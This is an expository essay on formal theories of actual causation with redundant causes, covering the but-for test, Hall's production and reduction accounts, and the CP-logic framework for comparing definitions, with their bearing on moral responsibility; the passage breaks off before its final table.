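# Formal definitions of actual causation when causes are redundant, and what each means for responsibility

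## Redundant causes and the but-for test

An act is causally redundant when the harm would have happened without it, because another cause was also acting or would have acted in its place. In the standard example, two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce the heart at exactly the same moment. Either bullet alone would have been fatal. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) treats it as obvious that each assassin is responsible for the death, even though neither could have prevented it.

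The simplest test for causes, however, clears both assassins. Lawyers call it the but-for test, and under it an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. The idea is at least as old as David Hume, and *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) quotes his 1748 statement that without the cause, the effect "never had existed". Both bullets hit the victim's heart, but he would still have died if either assassin had not fired. By this test, then, neither shot caused his death.

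Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many formal definitions of causation, hoping to improve on the but-for test. These definitions still disagree on a handful of standard cases, and *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the problem as open.

All of these definitions concern *actual causation*, the relation between one particular event and another that it caused. "Smoking causes cancer" is instead a claim about kinds of event, and it can be true even if a certain smoker's cancer had another cause. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives an example of a claim about particular events, in which a girl called Suzy breaks a window with a stone. The claim that her throw broke the window depends on what actually happened, since a boy called Billy might have broken the same window but didn't. People usually make such claims after the event, often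 to assign blame or liability, as when Suzy's parents have to pay for the glass.

Judging what caused a particular event still requires general knowledge about causes. In Halpern and Pearl's example, someone asking whether arson caused the forest fire of June 10, 2000 has to combine the knowledge that matches and lightning can set forests alight with the facts of that day.

### Computing a counterfactual

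The usual way to write down that general knowledge is a set of *structural equations*, in which the value of each variable comes from the variables that directly influence it. Suppose Suzy throws her stone with nobody else about. Three variables are enough, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't: ST (Suzy throws), SH (her stone hits) and WB (the window breaks). The equations, a shortened version of one of Hitchcock's models, are

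ST = 1; SH = ST; WB = SH.

The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, so the hit depends on the throw but not vice versa. Halpern and Pearl read each equation as a separate mechanism that an outside intervention could override without changing the others.

Such an override is an *intervention*. To work out what would have happened had Suzy not thrown, we replace the equation for ST with ST = 0, leave the other two equations unchanged, and solve in order. This gives SH = 0 and then WB = 0, so there is no hit and the window stays intact. This intervention is written do(ST = 0).

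If we instead intervene on the hit, with do(SH = 0), the window again stays whole, but ST is still 1. Suzy still threw, but her stone did not hit. An intervention changes only what lies downstream of it or, as the philosopher David Lewis put it, counterfactuals do not backtrack. This restriction matters in the cases below.

The but-for test now has an exact form. X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when

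1. X = x and Y = y are the actual values, and
2. there is some other value x′ of X such that, under do(X = x′), Y is no longer y.

This relation is also called *counterfactual dependence*. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) relaxes the second condition for models whose equations leave some outcomes open, requiring only that Y *might* have been different. Suzy's throw passes the but-for test because hers is the only stone, so there is no redundant cause.

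### Four standard cases

The but-for test can fail when there is a second route to the effect. Four small models cover much of the debate in the literature. In their equations, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The assassins are a case of *symmetric overdetermination*, in which two causes, each sufficient for the effect, bring it about together and in the same way. Let A1 and A2 stand for the two shots and V for the victim's death. The only equation is V = A1 ∨ A2, and the actual value of all three variables is 1.

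Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, supplies the second story. A trainee assassin is on a first mission, with a supervisor standing by in case the trainee loses nerve. If the trainee does not shoot, the supervisor will. The trainee shoots, and the victim dies. This is *early preemption*, in which one cause acts and thereby stops a backup process before it gets going. Write C for the trainee's shot, A for the supervisor's readiness to step in, D for the trainee's bullet in flight, B for the supervisor's shot and E for the death. The equations, in the form that Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, gives them, are

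D = C; B = A ∧ ¬C; E = D ∨ B.

The supervisor shoots only if ready and only if the trainee doesn't. The actual values are C = 1, A = 1, D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1.

In the third case Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's stone gets there first. Billy's arrives a split second later and flies through the air where the bottle used to be. This is *late preemption*: both processes run, and one brings about the effect before the other can finish. The trainee's supervisor never started, whereas Billy's stone is already in the air when the bottle breaks. ST and BT are the throws, SH and BH the hits, and BS the shattering:

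SH = ST; BH = BT ∧ ¬SH; BS = SH ∨ BH.

Both throws have the value 1, as do SH and BS, while BH is 0. The model must include the hits because with the throws alone the equation would be BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as the assassins' equation and would not distinguish Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Pearl point out that saying one event *rather than* another was the cause requires a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. Lawyers do much the same when they present evidence about which side a bullet entered from.

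The last case is a *switch*, an event that changes the route to an effect which would occur by either route. In a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, a railway engineer stands by a switch in the tracks as a train approaches. She flips it, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches its destination anyway, at the same time and in the same manner. With C for the flip, D for the train on the right-hand track, B for the train on the left-hand track and E for the arrival, the equations are

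D = C; B = ¬C; E = D ∨ B.

C, D and E are 1, and B is 0. Beckers reports that the majority view is that the flip did not cause the arrival, though people disagree about how to model the story. The disagreement is understandable, because setting A = 1 in the trainee's equations turns B = A ∧ ¬C into B = ¬C, which makes the trainee's model identical to the engineer's.

### The test on all four

Here is what happens on removing each person's contribution in turn, with the supervisor's readiness counted as a contribution.

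| Case | Intervention | Rest of the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | do(A1 = 0) | A2 = 1 | V = 1 |
| Overdetermination | do(A2 = 0) | A1 = 1 | V = 1 |
| Early preemption | do(C = 0) | A = 1, D = 0, B = 1 | E = 1 |
| Early preemption | do(A = 0) | C = 1, D = 1, B = 0 | E = 1 |
| Late preemption | do(ST = 0) | BT = 1, SH = 0, BH = 1 | BS = 1 |
| Late preemption | do(BT = 0) | ST = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 | BS = 1 |
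| Switch | do(C = 0) | D = 0, B = 1 | E = 1 |

The last column never changes, so under the but-for test nothing any of these people did counts as a cause. That is the majority verdict on the engineer, and it also seems right for Billy and the supervisor, but it seems plainly wrong for Suzy, the trainee and the assassins.

In the trainee's case, the bullet in flight passes the but-for test for causing the death, but no person's act passes, including the shot that fired the bullet. The intervention do(D = 0) removes the bullet but leaves the trainee's shot in place, because counterfactuals do not backtrack. The supervisor therefore holds fire, and the victim lives.

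Lewis's 1973 theory makes use of this quirk. He proposed that a cause need only connect to its effect through a chain of but-for steps. The shot is a but-for cause of the bullet's flight, and the flight is a but-for cause of the death, so the shot caused the death. This solution fails in other cases. In late preemption the chain breaks at the hit, because if Suzy's stone vanished just short of the bottle, Billy's stone would still shatter it. In the railway case the chain is complete, so the theory counts the flip as a cause of the train's arrival, which most people would want to deny. The flip put the train on the right-hand track and, with the switch set that way, the train would not have arrived if it had been missing from that track. Hitchcock presses a similar objection with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder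 and would not have survived without ducking, but nobody concludes that the boulder saved the hiker's life.

Halpern and Pearl give two reasons to doubt that describing the effect more exactly can rescue the but-for test. The idea is that Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later than Suzy's did, so the shattering at that exact instant perhaps did depend on her throw. Their first reason is an example from the philosopher Bennett, in which heavy April rain keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depended on the rain, but it would be odd to say that the rain caused the forest to burn. Their second reason involves a man called Joe, who cannot drink his favourite cocktail from the broken bottle on Tuesday night. If Suzy's throw caused the shattering, it also caused Joe to miss his drink, yet he would have missed it in the same way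 and at the same time if Billy's stone had broken the bottle.

### Why this comes before blame

Many accounts of moral responsibility require causation. In Beckers's paper on AI systems, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent had control over the act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other act would have avoided responsibility for it. If the but-for test defines causation in the second condition, neither assassin is responsible, whatever they knew or intended, because each can point out that the other would have brought about the death anyway.

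The trainee's excuse is even stranger because it depends on someone who never fired. Under this rule, a killer could escape responsibility by hiring a reliable backup, since doing so makes the death more certain but also means that the killer doesn't count as one of its causes.

Saying that nothing caused the harm is no better. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, dismiss that answer for a window that two stones break at once. A more promising answer is that the two acts caused the harm jointly. If neither shot had been fired, the victim would have lived, so the pair passes the test that each shot fails. But the same reasoning treats Billy the same as Suzy, even though his stone touched nothing, because the bottle would have survived if neither had thrown. The joint answer also leaves open how much of the pair's responsibility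 each member bears.

Lewis said he had no clear intuitions about symmetric overdetermination and declined to test theories against it. Some responsibility also doesn't require causation, as when a captain answers for whatever happens on the ship. Neither point helps much with the trainee, whose case is not symmetric and who holds no office like the captain's.

The table shows why the but-for test fails here. If the trainee had not fired, the supervisor would have, although the supervisor never actually fired. If we remove the trainee's shot but hold fixed the fact that the supervisor did not fire, the victim lives.

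 builds that thought into the test. The definition in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* replaces the cause with an action that does nothing, does the same to every backup action that the cause had forestalled, and only then checks for the effect.

This treatment doesn't work for the two assassins. The second assassin did fire, so the first shot makes a difference only if we suppose away something that happened. But if we may suppose away anything, Billy's throw also becomes a cause, because without Suzy's stone, whether the bottle breaks depends on his. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* responds by distinguishing two kinds of causation, dependence and *production*, which is the bringing about of an effect through what actually occurred. Beckers, writing on nondeterministic models, objects that the debate has focused almost entirely on technical ways of ignoring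 the backup, and hardly at all on why anyone should care what would happen if it were ignored. Both objections lead back to the choice of what else may change when we imagine the act away, which is implicit in the but-for test and has to be made explicit in every rival definition.

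## Ned Hall's accounts: production, dependence and reductions

Hall has given two answers to the question of what else may change when we imagine that an act did not happen. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), he kept the but-for test unchanged and added a second causal relation, production. In 2007 he proposed a single rule that applies the but-for test to pared-down versions of what actually happened.

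### Five theses about causes

The 2004 argument starts from five claims, to which Hall gives these names:

1. *Transitivity*: whatever causes one of an event's causes is itself a cause of that event.
2. *Locality*: a chain of intermediate events, continuous in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
3. *Intrinsicness*: whether a process is causal depends on what goes on within it and on the laws of nature, whatever its surroundings.
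4. *Dependence*: if one event would not have occurred without another, wholly distinct event, then the second is a cause of the first.
5. *Omissions*: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

Hall uses "cause" broadly. The causes of a forest fire include the oxygen in the air as well as the lightning, even though people wouldn't normally mention the oxygen when asked what started the fire.

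Defenders of counterfactual theories need the first three theses to handle redundant causes. Lewis uses transitivity to count the trainee's shot as a cause, because a chain of but-for steps connects it to the effect. No such chain connects Suzy's throw to the shattering. One remedy is to appeal to locality, since her stone has a continuous path to the shattering and Billy's does not. Another is to appeal to intrinsicness. If Billy had stayed home, Suzy's throw would have been a but-for cause of the shattering. Her throw, the stone's flight and the impact are much the same when he is there, so her throw should count as a cause then too.

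Suzy's throw can cause the bottle to shatter without affecting when or how it shatters. Hall illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Steve Yablo in which Billy throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, an onboard computer and its own propulsion. It is programmed to make sure that the bottle shatters at exactly the time and in exactly the way it actually does. Suzy's aim is perfect, so her rock breaks the bottle and the Smart Rock never has to intervene. If she had not thrown, the Smart Rock would have shattered the bottle at the same time and in the same way.

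### Double prevention

The five theses conflict in a story about the same two people as adults. Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target, with Billy as her only escort. An enemy pilot, whom Hall calls Enemy, turns up in a fighter. Billy shoots him down hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never notices, and she bombs the target. Had Billy not fired, Enemy would have shot her down. Hall calls this *double prevention*, in which one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third.

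Hall adds that Enemy was up in time for his patrol only because his alarm clock rang. Let R stand for the ringing, P for Enemy's patrol, K for Billy's shot, T for Enemy's attack on Suzy, F for Suzy's flight and G for the bombing. Then

P = R; K = P; T = P ∧ ¬K; G = F ∧ ¬T.

Every variable except T has the value 1. Under do(K = 0), Enemy attacks, so T = 1 and G = 0. The bombing therefore depends on Billy's shot, and by the dependence thesis the shot is a cause of the bombing.

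That verdict conflicts with locality, because nothing travels from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane. Hall argues that a string of omissions, the things Enemy failed to do on the way to his attack, need not fill the gap, because it need not meet Suzy anywhere. If she would have swerved when Enemy came at her, he would have caught her somewhere she never actually flew. If double prevention counts as action at a distance, so do ordinary collisions between elastic balls, whenever one collision prevents a second that would have prevented a third.

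The conflict with intrinsicness arises because events at Enemy's base affect whether the bombing depends on Billy's shot. Suppose that when Billy fired, Enemy was waiting for radio orders, which would have been to attack the nearest target. Now change only the intentions of Enemy's superiors, so that they would have called him home. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight are the same as before in every detail, but the bombing no longer depends on the shot. Counting the superiors' intentions among the causes of the bombing could restore intrinsicness, but Hall dismisses this as ridiculous.

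Transitivity gives an implausible result here. Billy's shot depends on the alarm clock, since without the ringing there would have been no Enemy to shoot at, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot. If both steps are causal and causation is transitive, the enemy's alarm clock helped to cause the bombing of the enemy's target. Yet under do(R = 0) there is no patrol, no shot and no attack, and the bombing still goes ahead. The ringing only created a threat and also brought about its removal.

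Omissions raise the same problem. The bombing depends on the absence of Enemy's attack, but no continuous chain of events connects that absence to the bombing. Events also depend on far too many absences. Hall's typing, for example, depended on no meteorite striking his house a moment earlier, and he leaves open which such absences should count as causes.

### Two relations

Hall keeps all five theses by dividing them between two relations. Dependence and Omissions are true of counterfactual dependence, while Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production. Suzy's throw produces the bottle's shattering, though the shattering does not depend on it. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, which does not produce it. Hall admits that his arguments show which theses conflict but do not prove that they fall into exactly these two groups. He adopts that division as a working hypothesis.

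Hall regards production as more central than dependence. People call Suzy's throw a cause without hesitating, but Hall found in informal polling that judgements about whether the escort's shot was a cause vary a good deal.

For choices, though, dependence is what matters. Suppose all you want is for your team to win, and it will certainly win if you stay on the sidelines but probably lose if you play. You could help produce a victory only by playing, but you should sit out. Production can still matter to a choice if the person choosing cares about it. Hall notes that if something awful is going to happen whatever you do, it may still matter to you whether you are one of those who bring it about. Each of the two assassins is in that position.

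If responsibility required dependence, the assassins and the trainee would not be responsible, just as under the but-for test. If it required production, they would all be responsible, but someone who killed by disabling a safeguard would not be, because that is double prevention. If either relation were enough, all of them would be responsible.

Hall leaves unsolved a variant in which Suzy has a second escort, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. Billy's shot now neither produces the bombing nor affects whether it happens, yet people are somewhat inclined to give him part of the credit. That inclination mostly disappears if the backup is a Shield of Invulnerability around Suzy's plane instead of a second pilot. Hall considers holding fixed the fact that the second escort does not fire, an idea he again owes to Yablo, but he is not at all sure that it will work.

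### What production is

Hall introduces production with diagrams of neurons. Suppose three neurons are connected in a row. The first fires and stimulates the second, whose firing stimulates the third, so the first firing produces the last. A neuron can also have an inhibitory connection, which stops another from firing. In the diagram of the bombing, a signal runs from Suzy's neuron to the bombing. Billy's neuron sits off to one side, and its only contribution is to stop a neuron that would have started the attack from firing.

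The formal definition replaces this picture with a test of sufficiency. It assumes deterministic laws, no backward causation and no action across a gap in time. Take a set S of events that all occur at time t. S is *sufficient* for a later event e if it follows from the laws that e occurs, given that

- every event in S occurs at t, and
- no other event occurs at t.

S is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller set drawn from it is sufficient. The second premise is normally false, since other events also occur at t, but that does not matter. The but-for test removes one event and leaves the rest in place, while Hall keeps a few events, removes everything else and works out what would follow under the laws.

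Hall's first idea is that if exactly one set of events at a given time is minimally sufficient for e, its members are the producers of e at that time. In the bombing example, the set at the time of Billy's shot includes Suzy's flight but nothing Billy does, because if only her flight were happening, there would be no Enemy and she would reach her target unaided.

Two neuron diagrams spoil this simple version. In one, two neurons plainly produce the effect together, but the effect would have occurred with only one of them, so the minimal set leaves a producer out. In the other, a special case of double prevention, the minimal set includes an event that produces nothing. Hall therefore requires the sets at different times to fit together. Let S₀ and S₁ be the unique minimally sufficient sets for e at an earlier and a later time. Then

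1. each event in S₁ must itself have a unique minimally sufficient set at the earlier time, and
2. those sets taken together must be exactly S₀.

In other words, tracing e's producers back through the intermediate events must give the same answer as finding them directly. If this holds at every time from t up to e, then e has a *pure causal history* back to t.

Redundant causes violate the uniqueness condition. When both stones are in the air, either Suzy's or Billy's alone would be enough to shatter the bottle, so there are two minimally sufficient sets. Hall handles these cases using intrinsicness. He looks for a possible situation, under the same laws, in which the effect has a pure causal history, and uses it as a blueprint. If c and e belong to an actual course of events that matches the blueprint, c is a *proximate cause* of e. Production is then a chain of one or more proximate causes.

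Suzy's blueprint is the situation without Billy. It contains a throw, a flight and an impact, and the actual situation contains a matching sequence, so she produced the shattering. Billy's blueprint is the situation without Suzy, which contains a throw, a flight and an impact by his stone. In the actual situation his stone passes through empty air, so nothing matches that impact and he did not produce the shattering. The trainee counts as a producer for the same reason as Suzy. The supervisor does not, because the blueprint without the trainee includes a shot that the supervisor never fired.

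Both assassins also count as producers on Hall's account, though he does not discuss them. Each shot has a blueprint in which it is the only one, and the actual events contain a match for each blueprint. These matches are rougher than in the bottle case, because a heart that two bullets pierce at once is not an exact duplicate of a heart pierced by one. Hall already has to allow some inexactness for the bottle, since the gravity of Billy's stone minutely alters the path of Suzy's, but he leaves the question of how much to other work. A strict standard would rule out both assassins as producers, while a very loose one might allow matches for Billy's throw.

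### Defaults and reductions

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, traced the trouble to the fact that structural equations do not distinguish a thing's default state from deviations from it. A neuron's default is to rest, and firing is a deviation. Hall considers this gap the most philosophically interesting of several deep problems for the standard structural-equations accounts.

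His own alarm-clock story shows why the gap matters. Start the story at Enemy's patrol, take Suzy's flight for granted, and let N be 1 if Enemy stays away. The equations become

K = P; N = ¬P; G = K ∨ N.

If we take the supervisor's readiness for granted in the trainee's story, the equations are D = C, B = ¬C and E = D ∨ B. Apart from the letters, these are the equations of the patrol story, and the actual values match too. The patrol corresponds to the trainee's shot, and the bombing to the death. So under any definition that uses only equations and values, if the trainee caused the death, Enemy caused the bombing of his own side's target by going on patrol.

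In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock accept that a definition of actual causation must involve more than the structural equations, because of examples like this from Hall and others. The stories differ in what the values stand for, since B = 1 means that somebody fires a gun and N = 1 means that somebody does not turn up. Labelling values as default or deviant adds the information that the first is an event and the second is not.

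A *reduction* of the actual situation is a variant with the same laws in which fewer events occur and no new ones do. Some variables return from deviant to default values, and none change from default to deviant. Without defaults, the ban on new events would be impossibly strict. If Suzy had not thrown, her arm would have stayed at her side, and in 2004 Hall was willing to call that an event too. If a resting arm counts as a default state, removing her throw adds no new event.

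The rule is then that C causes E if E depends on C either

- in the actual situation, or
- in some reduction in which C and E both still occur.

The ban on new events applies to the reduction but not to the but-for test that follows, so when we remove C from the reduction, the laws may bring about events that never actually happened. The rule applies to the three kinds of redundant cause as follows.

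| Case | Candidate | Removed first | Is the result a reduction? | Effect without the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | First shot, A1 | A2 | Yes: A1 and V remain | V = 0 |
| Early preemption | Trainee's shot, C | A | Yes: C, D and E remain | E = 0 |
| Early preemption | Supervisor's readiness, A | C | No: the supervisor fires | – |
| Late preemption | Suzy's throw, ST | BT | Yes: ST, SH and BS remain | BS = 0 |
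| Late preemption | Billy's throw, BT | ST | No: Billy's stone hits | – |

The ban on new events keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. To make the shattering depend on his throw, we have to remove Suzy's throw or have her stone vanish in mid-air. Billy's stone then hits the bottle, which it never did in the actual situation, so the hit is a new event and the variant is not a reduction. If we suppress his hit as well, the bottle stays whole and there is no effect left to test. If we leave Suzy's stone alone, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws. The supervisor is likewise excluded, because removing the trainee's shot would make the supervisor fire, which is also a new event.

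### What the single rule gains

Hall's 2007 rule covers the cases that led him to separate production from dependence, and it makes the two relations two ways of passing a single test. The bombing depends on Billy's shot in the actual situation, so his shot is a cause of the bombing in the same sense that Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering.

Enemy's alarm clock no longer counts as a cause of the bombing. The bombing does not depend on it in the actual situation, and no reduction creates that dependence, because removing Billy's shot while leaving Enemy on patrol would lead to an attack that never happened. The patrol is ruled out for the same reason, even though it looked like the trainee's shot in the equations. The account therefore gives up transitivity, since the alarm clock caused Billy's shot and the shot caused the bombing, but the alarm clock did not cause the bombing. It also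 gives up locality, and intrinsicness in its general form, because the escort's distant shot now counts as a full cause.

The rule also settles the variant with the second escort. Removing the second escort produces no new event while Billy is there to shoot Enemy down. In that reduction the bombing depends on Billy, so he gets credit. He also gets credit when the backup is the Shield of Invulnerability, if having a shield is a deviation. In 2004 Hall judged that crediting Billy in that case takes great strain. The rule fits that judgement only if we treat the shield as part of the plane's default state.

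The two accounts disagree about the railway engineer. Under the 2004 definition, she is one of the producers of the arrival, because her flip and the approaching train together produce the train's presence on the right-hand track, which produces the arrival, and production is transitive. Under the 2007 rule, she is not a cause. The arrival does not depend on her flip, and in the model with just the flip, the two tracks and the arrival, removing any event would not make it depend on her flip.

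### Trouble with reductions

In *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*, Hitchcock (2009) answered Hall's critique of the structural-equations accounts, presented counterexamples to Hall's new theory and offered a diagnosis of them. The paper was online by March 2008, and Halpern cited it in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). He declined to compare his own use of defaults with Hall's because, he said, Hitchcock had pointed out "a number of serious problems" with Hall's approach.

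Like Hitchcock's examples, a case Hall gave in 2004 is a problem for the 2007 rule. He used it to show that a cause can produce an effect that does not depend on it. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. Had she not thrown, her hand would have dropped onto a switch, and a catapult would have hurled a brick through the same window. Her throw obviously broke the window. But the catapult never fired, so there is no firing for a reduction to remove. If the loaded catapult counts as part of the background, no reduction removes it either, and the 2007 rule implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the window to break.

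The natural reply is that being loaded is a deviant state, since catapults do not load themselves. If we unload the catapult, the breaking depends on Suzy's throw, as it should. But the same move threatens the verdict on the engineer. If the presence of the left-hand track also counts as a deviation, we can remove that track. The train then arrives only because she flipped the switch, so she becomes a cause of its arrival. A defender of the rule can still say that a loaded catapult is a deviation and a sound track is not, which seems reasonable but relies on knowledge of catapults and railways.

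The ban on new events creates a different problem. Suppose that if the second assassin had not fired, he would have telephoned his employer to explain. The call has nothing to do with the victim's death, but removing the second shot now adds an event that did not actually happen. The result is therefore not a reduction, and the first assassin no longer counts as a cause of the death. If the first assassin would also have telephoned after not firing, neither assassin counts as a cause.

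A better reply here is to remove more. If we remove the second assassin's telephone along with his shot, the first shot and the death remain, there is no call, and the death depends on the first shot. In 2004, Hall assumed that a world in which nothing at all happens will stay that way. Any unwanted new event therefore needs something that actually occurred, and we can usually remove that too, so this kind of reply is widely available. It fails only if everything the new event needs is also needed for the first killing.

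The catapult case is the harder objection, and its force depends entirely on which states are defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock concede in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* that anyone who adds defaults to a causal model has to justify them, as well as the equations and the choice of variables. They add that "default" and "normality" have several interpretations, all of them relevant to causation, which makes the justification delicate. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticises the arguments that Halpern and others gave for adding such a distinction. Later work still uses it, however. In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow (2023) builds a theory on tracing processes from cause to effect, and his tracing rules presuppose a distinction between default states of the world and departures from them.

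## A common form for the definitions

Hall stated production in terms of sufficient sets and his 2007 rule in terms of reductions, and other authors use other formalisms. Anyone comparing two definitions therefore has to run both on a stock of examples and note where they disagree. In *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic*, Beckers and Vennekens (2014) restated four definitions as settings of one procedure to allow a more direct comparison. In this form, the definitions differ only in how they sort the causal laws of a situation.

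### Laws, trees and stories

The procedure uses CP-logic (Causal Probabilistic logic), a language for causal laws that involve chance. Vennekens (2009) set out the language in full in *CP-logic*. A *causal law* has a condition and one or more possible outcomes, each with a probability. Once the condition holds, the law applies and chance selects an outcome. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that nothing happens.

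Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's throw breaks it with probability 0.9, and Billy's with probability 0.8. Four laws describe the situation:

1. Suzy ←
2. Billy ←
3. (Breaks : 0.9) ← Suzy
4. (Breaks : 0.8) ← Billy

The condition is on the right of the arrow and the outcome on the left. Laws 1 and 2 have no condition and only one outcome, so both throws are certain to happen. A structural equation would have to combine the two ways of breaking the bottle, as in BS = ST ∨ BT. In CP-logic, each way has its own law, so we can delete one and keep the other.

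Every variable starts out false, which is its default value, and a law can only make it true. Letting the laws apply one at a time generates a *probability tree*. Each node of the tree is a state of affairs, and the branches leaving it are the possible outcomes of the law that applies there. If Suzy's stone arrives first, the tree has four complete paths:

| Suzy's stone | Billy's stone | Bottle | Probability |
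|---|---|---|---|
| On target | On target | Broken | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| On target | Off target | Broken | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Off target | On target | Broken | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Off target | Off target | Whole | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The bottle therefore breaks with probability 0.98. A *story* is a single path through the tree, and late preemption is the path in the top row. In this path, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle, and Billy's law then applies but has no effect because the bottle is already broken.

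A different tree for the same laws has Billy's stone arriving first. The bottle still breaks with probability 0.98, because all the trees for a given set of laws give the final outcomes the same probabilities. The trees differ in the order of events, and that order determines whose stone broke the bottle.

In *Actual causation in CP-logic*, Vennekens (2011) considers this a reason to prefer CP-logic to structural equations. The usual equations for late preemption include BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, which builds Suzy's head start into the model. If Billy's stone had arrived first, we would need different equations. Vennekens objects that the order of arrival is an accident of one story and should not be mixed with general facts, such as the fact that stones break bottles. In CP-logic, the same four laws apply whichever stone arrives first.

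Conditions can also include absences. In the trainee's case, the supervisor's law is B ← A ∧ ¬C, where C is the trainee's shot. This law applies only once C has become impossible. If C only had to be false so far, the supervisor could shoot before the trainee had decided whether to shoot.

Laws apply one at a time, so no two events in a tree are simultaneous. In his doctoral thesis, *Actual Causation*, Beckers (2016) represents two stones that hit together with two stories, one for each order, and counts a throw as a cause if it is a cause in at least one of them. He notes that we could instead require causation in both orders, in which case neither throw would be a cause. He chose the lenient rule because most authors think that both are causes. The two assassins count as causes by the same stipulation, and the framework gives no independent reason to count them.

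### The procedure

Suppose that C and E both happened in a story b, and we want to know whether C caused E.

1. Pick out the *intrinsic* laws and the *irrelevant* laws, using the rules that the chosen definition supplies.
2. Fix each intrinsic law, so that it is certain to have the outcome it had in the story.
3. Delete the irrelevant laws.
4. Leave every other law with its original probabilities.
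5. Remove C by striking it from the outcomes of every law that could produce it.
6. Calculate the probability that E does not happen. If it is greater than zero, C caused E.

Steps 2 to 4 turn the original laws into a revised set, for which Beckers and Vennekens give the formula

T′ = [T \ (Irr ∪ Int)] ∪ Intᵇ.

T is the original set of laws, and T′ is the revised one. Irr is the set of irrelevant laws, and Int is the set of intrinsic laws. The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and \ takes the second set out of the first. The superscript b means that each law in Int now has only the outcome it had in story b. Then C is an actual cause of E when

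P(¬E | do(¬C)) > 0,

with the probability calculated from T′. As before, do(¬C) is the intervention that prevents C.

The formula needs a small correction because a law can be both intrinsic and irrelevant, as Billy's law is under some of the definitions below. Read literally, the formula removes such a law and then puts it back. Beckers and Vennekens say that irrelevant laws should be ignored, so Int must contain only the intrinsic laws that are not irrelevant.

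The last step requires only that E *might* not have happened, because a law that never applied has no actual outcome to hold fixed. If the trainee's supervisor hits nine times out of ten, there is no fact about whether a shot the supervisor never fired would have hit. Under Vennekens's stricter 2011 definition, C was a cause only if E was certain not to happen without C.

### Four ways to sort the laws

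*Dependence* is the but-for test. Under it, no law is irrelevant, and every law that applied in the story is intrinsic. The test removes only C, so everything else that happened keeps its outcome and every backup stays in place. In the top-row story, both stones are then certain to break the bottle if thrown. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's stone still breaks the bottle, so the bottle has no chance of surviving and her throw is not a cause.

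*Production* fixes the same laws but deletes many others as irrelevant. A law is irrelevant if it did not apply before E, or if its effect was already true when it applied. These laws are deleted because production runs only through what actually occurred, which excludes backup causes and causes that came too late. Only one law then remains for each event that happened on the way to E, so removing C prevents E only if C is on the chain of laws leading to E. Beckers and Vennekens prove that this setting agrees with Hall's 2004 definition in every situation that a neuron diagram can represent.

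*Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2012) introduces the definition *BV12*. It also fixes every law that applied. A law is irrelevant if it had not applied by the time E happened but still could have. This rule rests on the principle that the absence of C should explain every difference between the imagined course of events and the actual one. If a law could have applied before E even with C present, then its applying in the imagined case is not due to C's absence, so the definition deletes it. The definition keeps a law that had already become impossible, because C may have made it impossible, in which case removing C should make it possible again.

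Hall's story of the bomber and its escort separates BV12 from Production. Two of its laws are

Attack ← Patrol ∧ ¬Shot
Bombing ← Flight ∧ ¬Attack.

Billy's shot made the attack impossible before the bombing. BV12 therefore keeps the attack law, so without the shot, Enemy attacks and the bombing is certain to fail. Production deletes the attack law because it never applied. With that law deleted, Suzy bombs the target whether or not Billy shoots. His shot is therefore a cause under BV12 but not under Production.

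BV12 also keeps the supervisor's law in the trainee's case, for the same reason. If the supervisor is certain to shoot and kill, the victim would die even without the trainee's shot, so BV12 does not count that shot as a cause. In his thesis, Beckers reports that, on a list of examples, BV12 differs from Hall's judgements only on early preemption.

*Hall07* is the authors' version of Hall's 2007 rule. It deletes nothing and fixes fewer laws, only the *necessary* ones. A law is necessary if it applies, with the same outcome, in every reduction of the story in which C and E both still occur. If a law's outcome differs between such reductions, the law isn't essential to the story, so Hall07 leaves its outcome to chance.

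### The grid

Two rules for fixing laws and three for deleting them make six combinations.

| Laws deleted | Fix every law that applied | Fix only necessary laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dependence | Hall07 |
| Those that had not applied before E but still could have | BV12 | BV07 |
| Those that did not apply before E, or whose effect was already true | Production | Production07 |

BV07 and Production07 are new. Beckers and Vennekens name them but do not argue for them, and their cells are empty in Beckers's thesis. In the left-hand column, Production deletes everything BV12 deletes and more, while Dependence deletes nothing, which is why Beckers calls BV12 a compromise between the two.

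The six definitions give these results for the top-row story, in which both stones are on target and Suzy's arrives first. Each figure is the probability that the bottle survives when we remove one throw.

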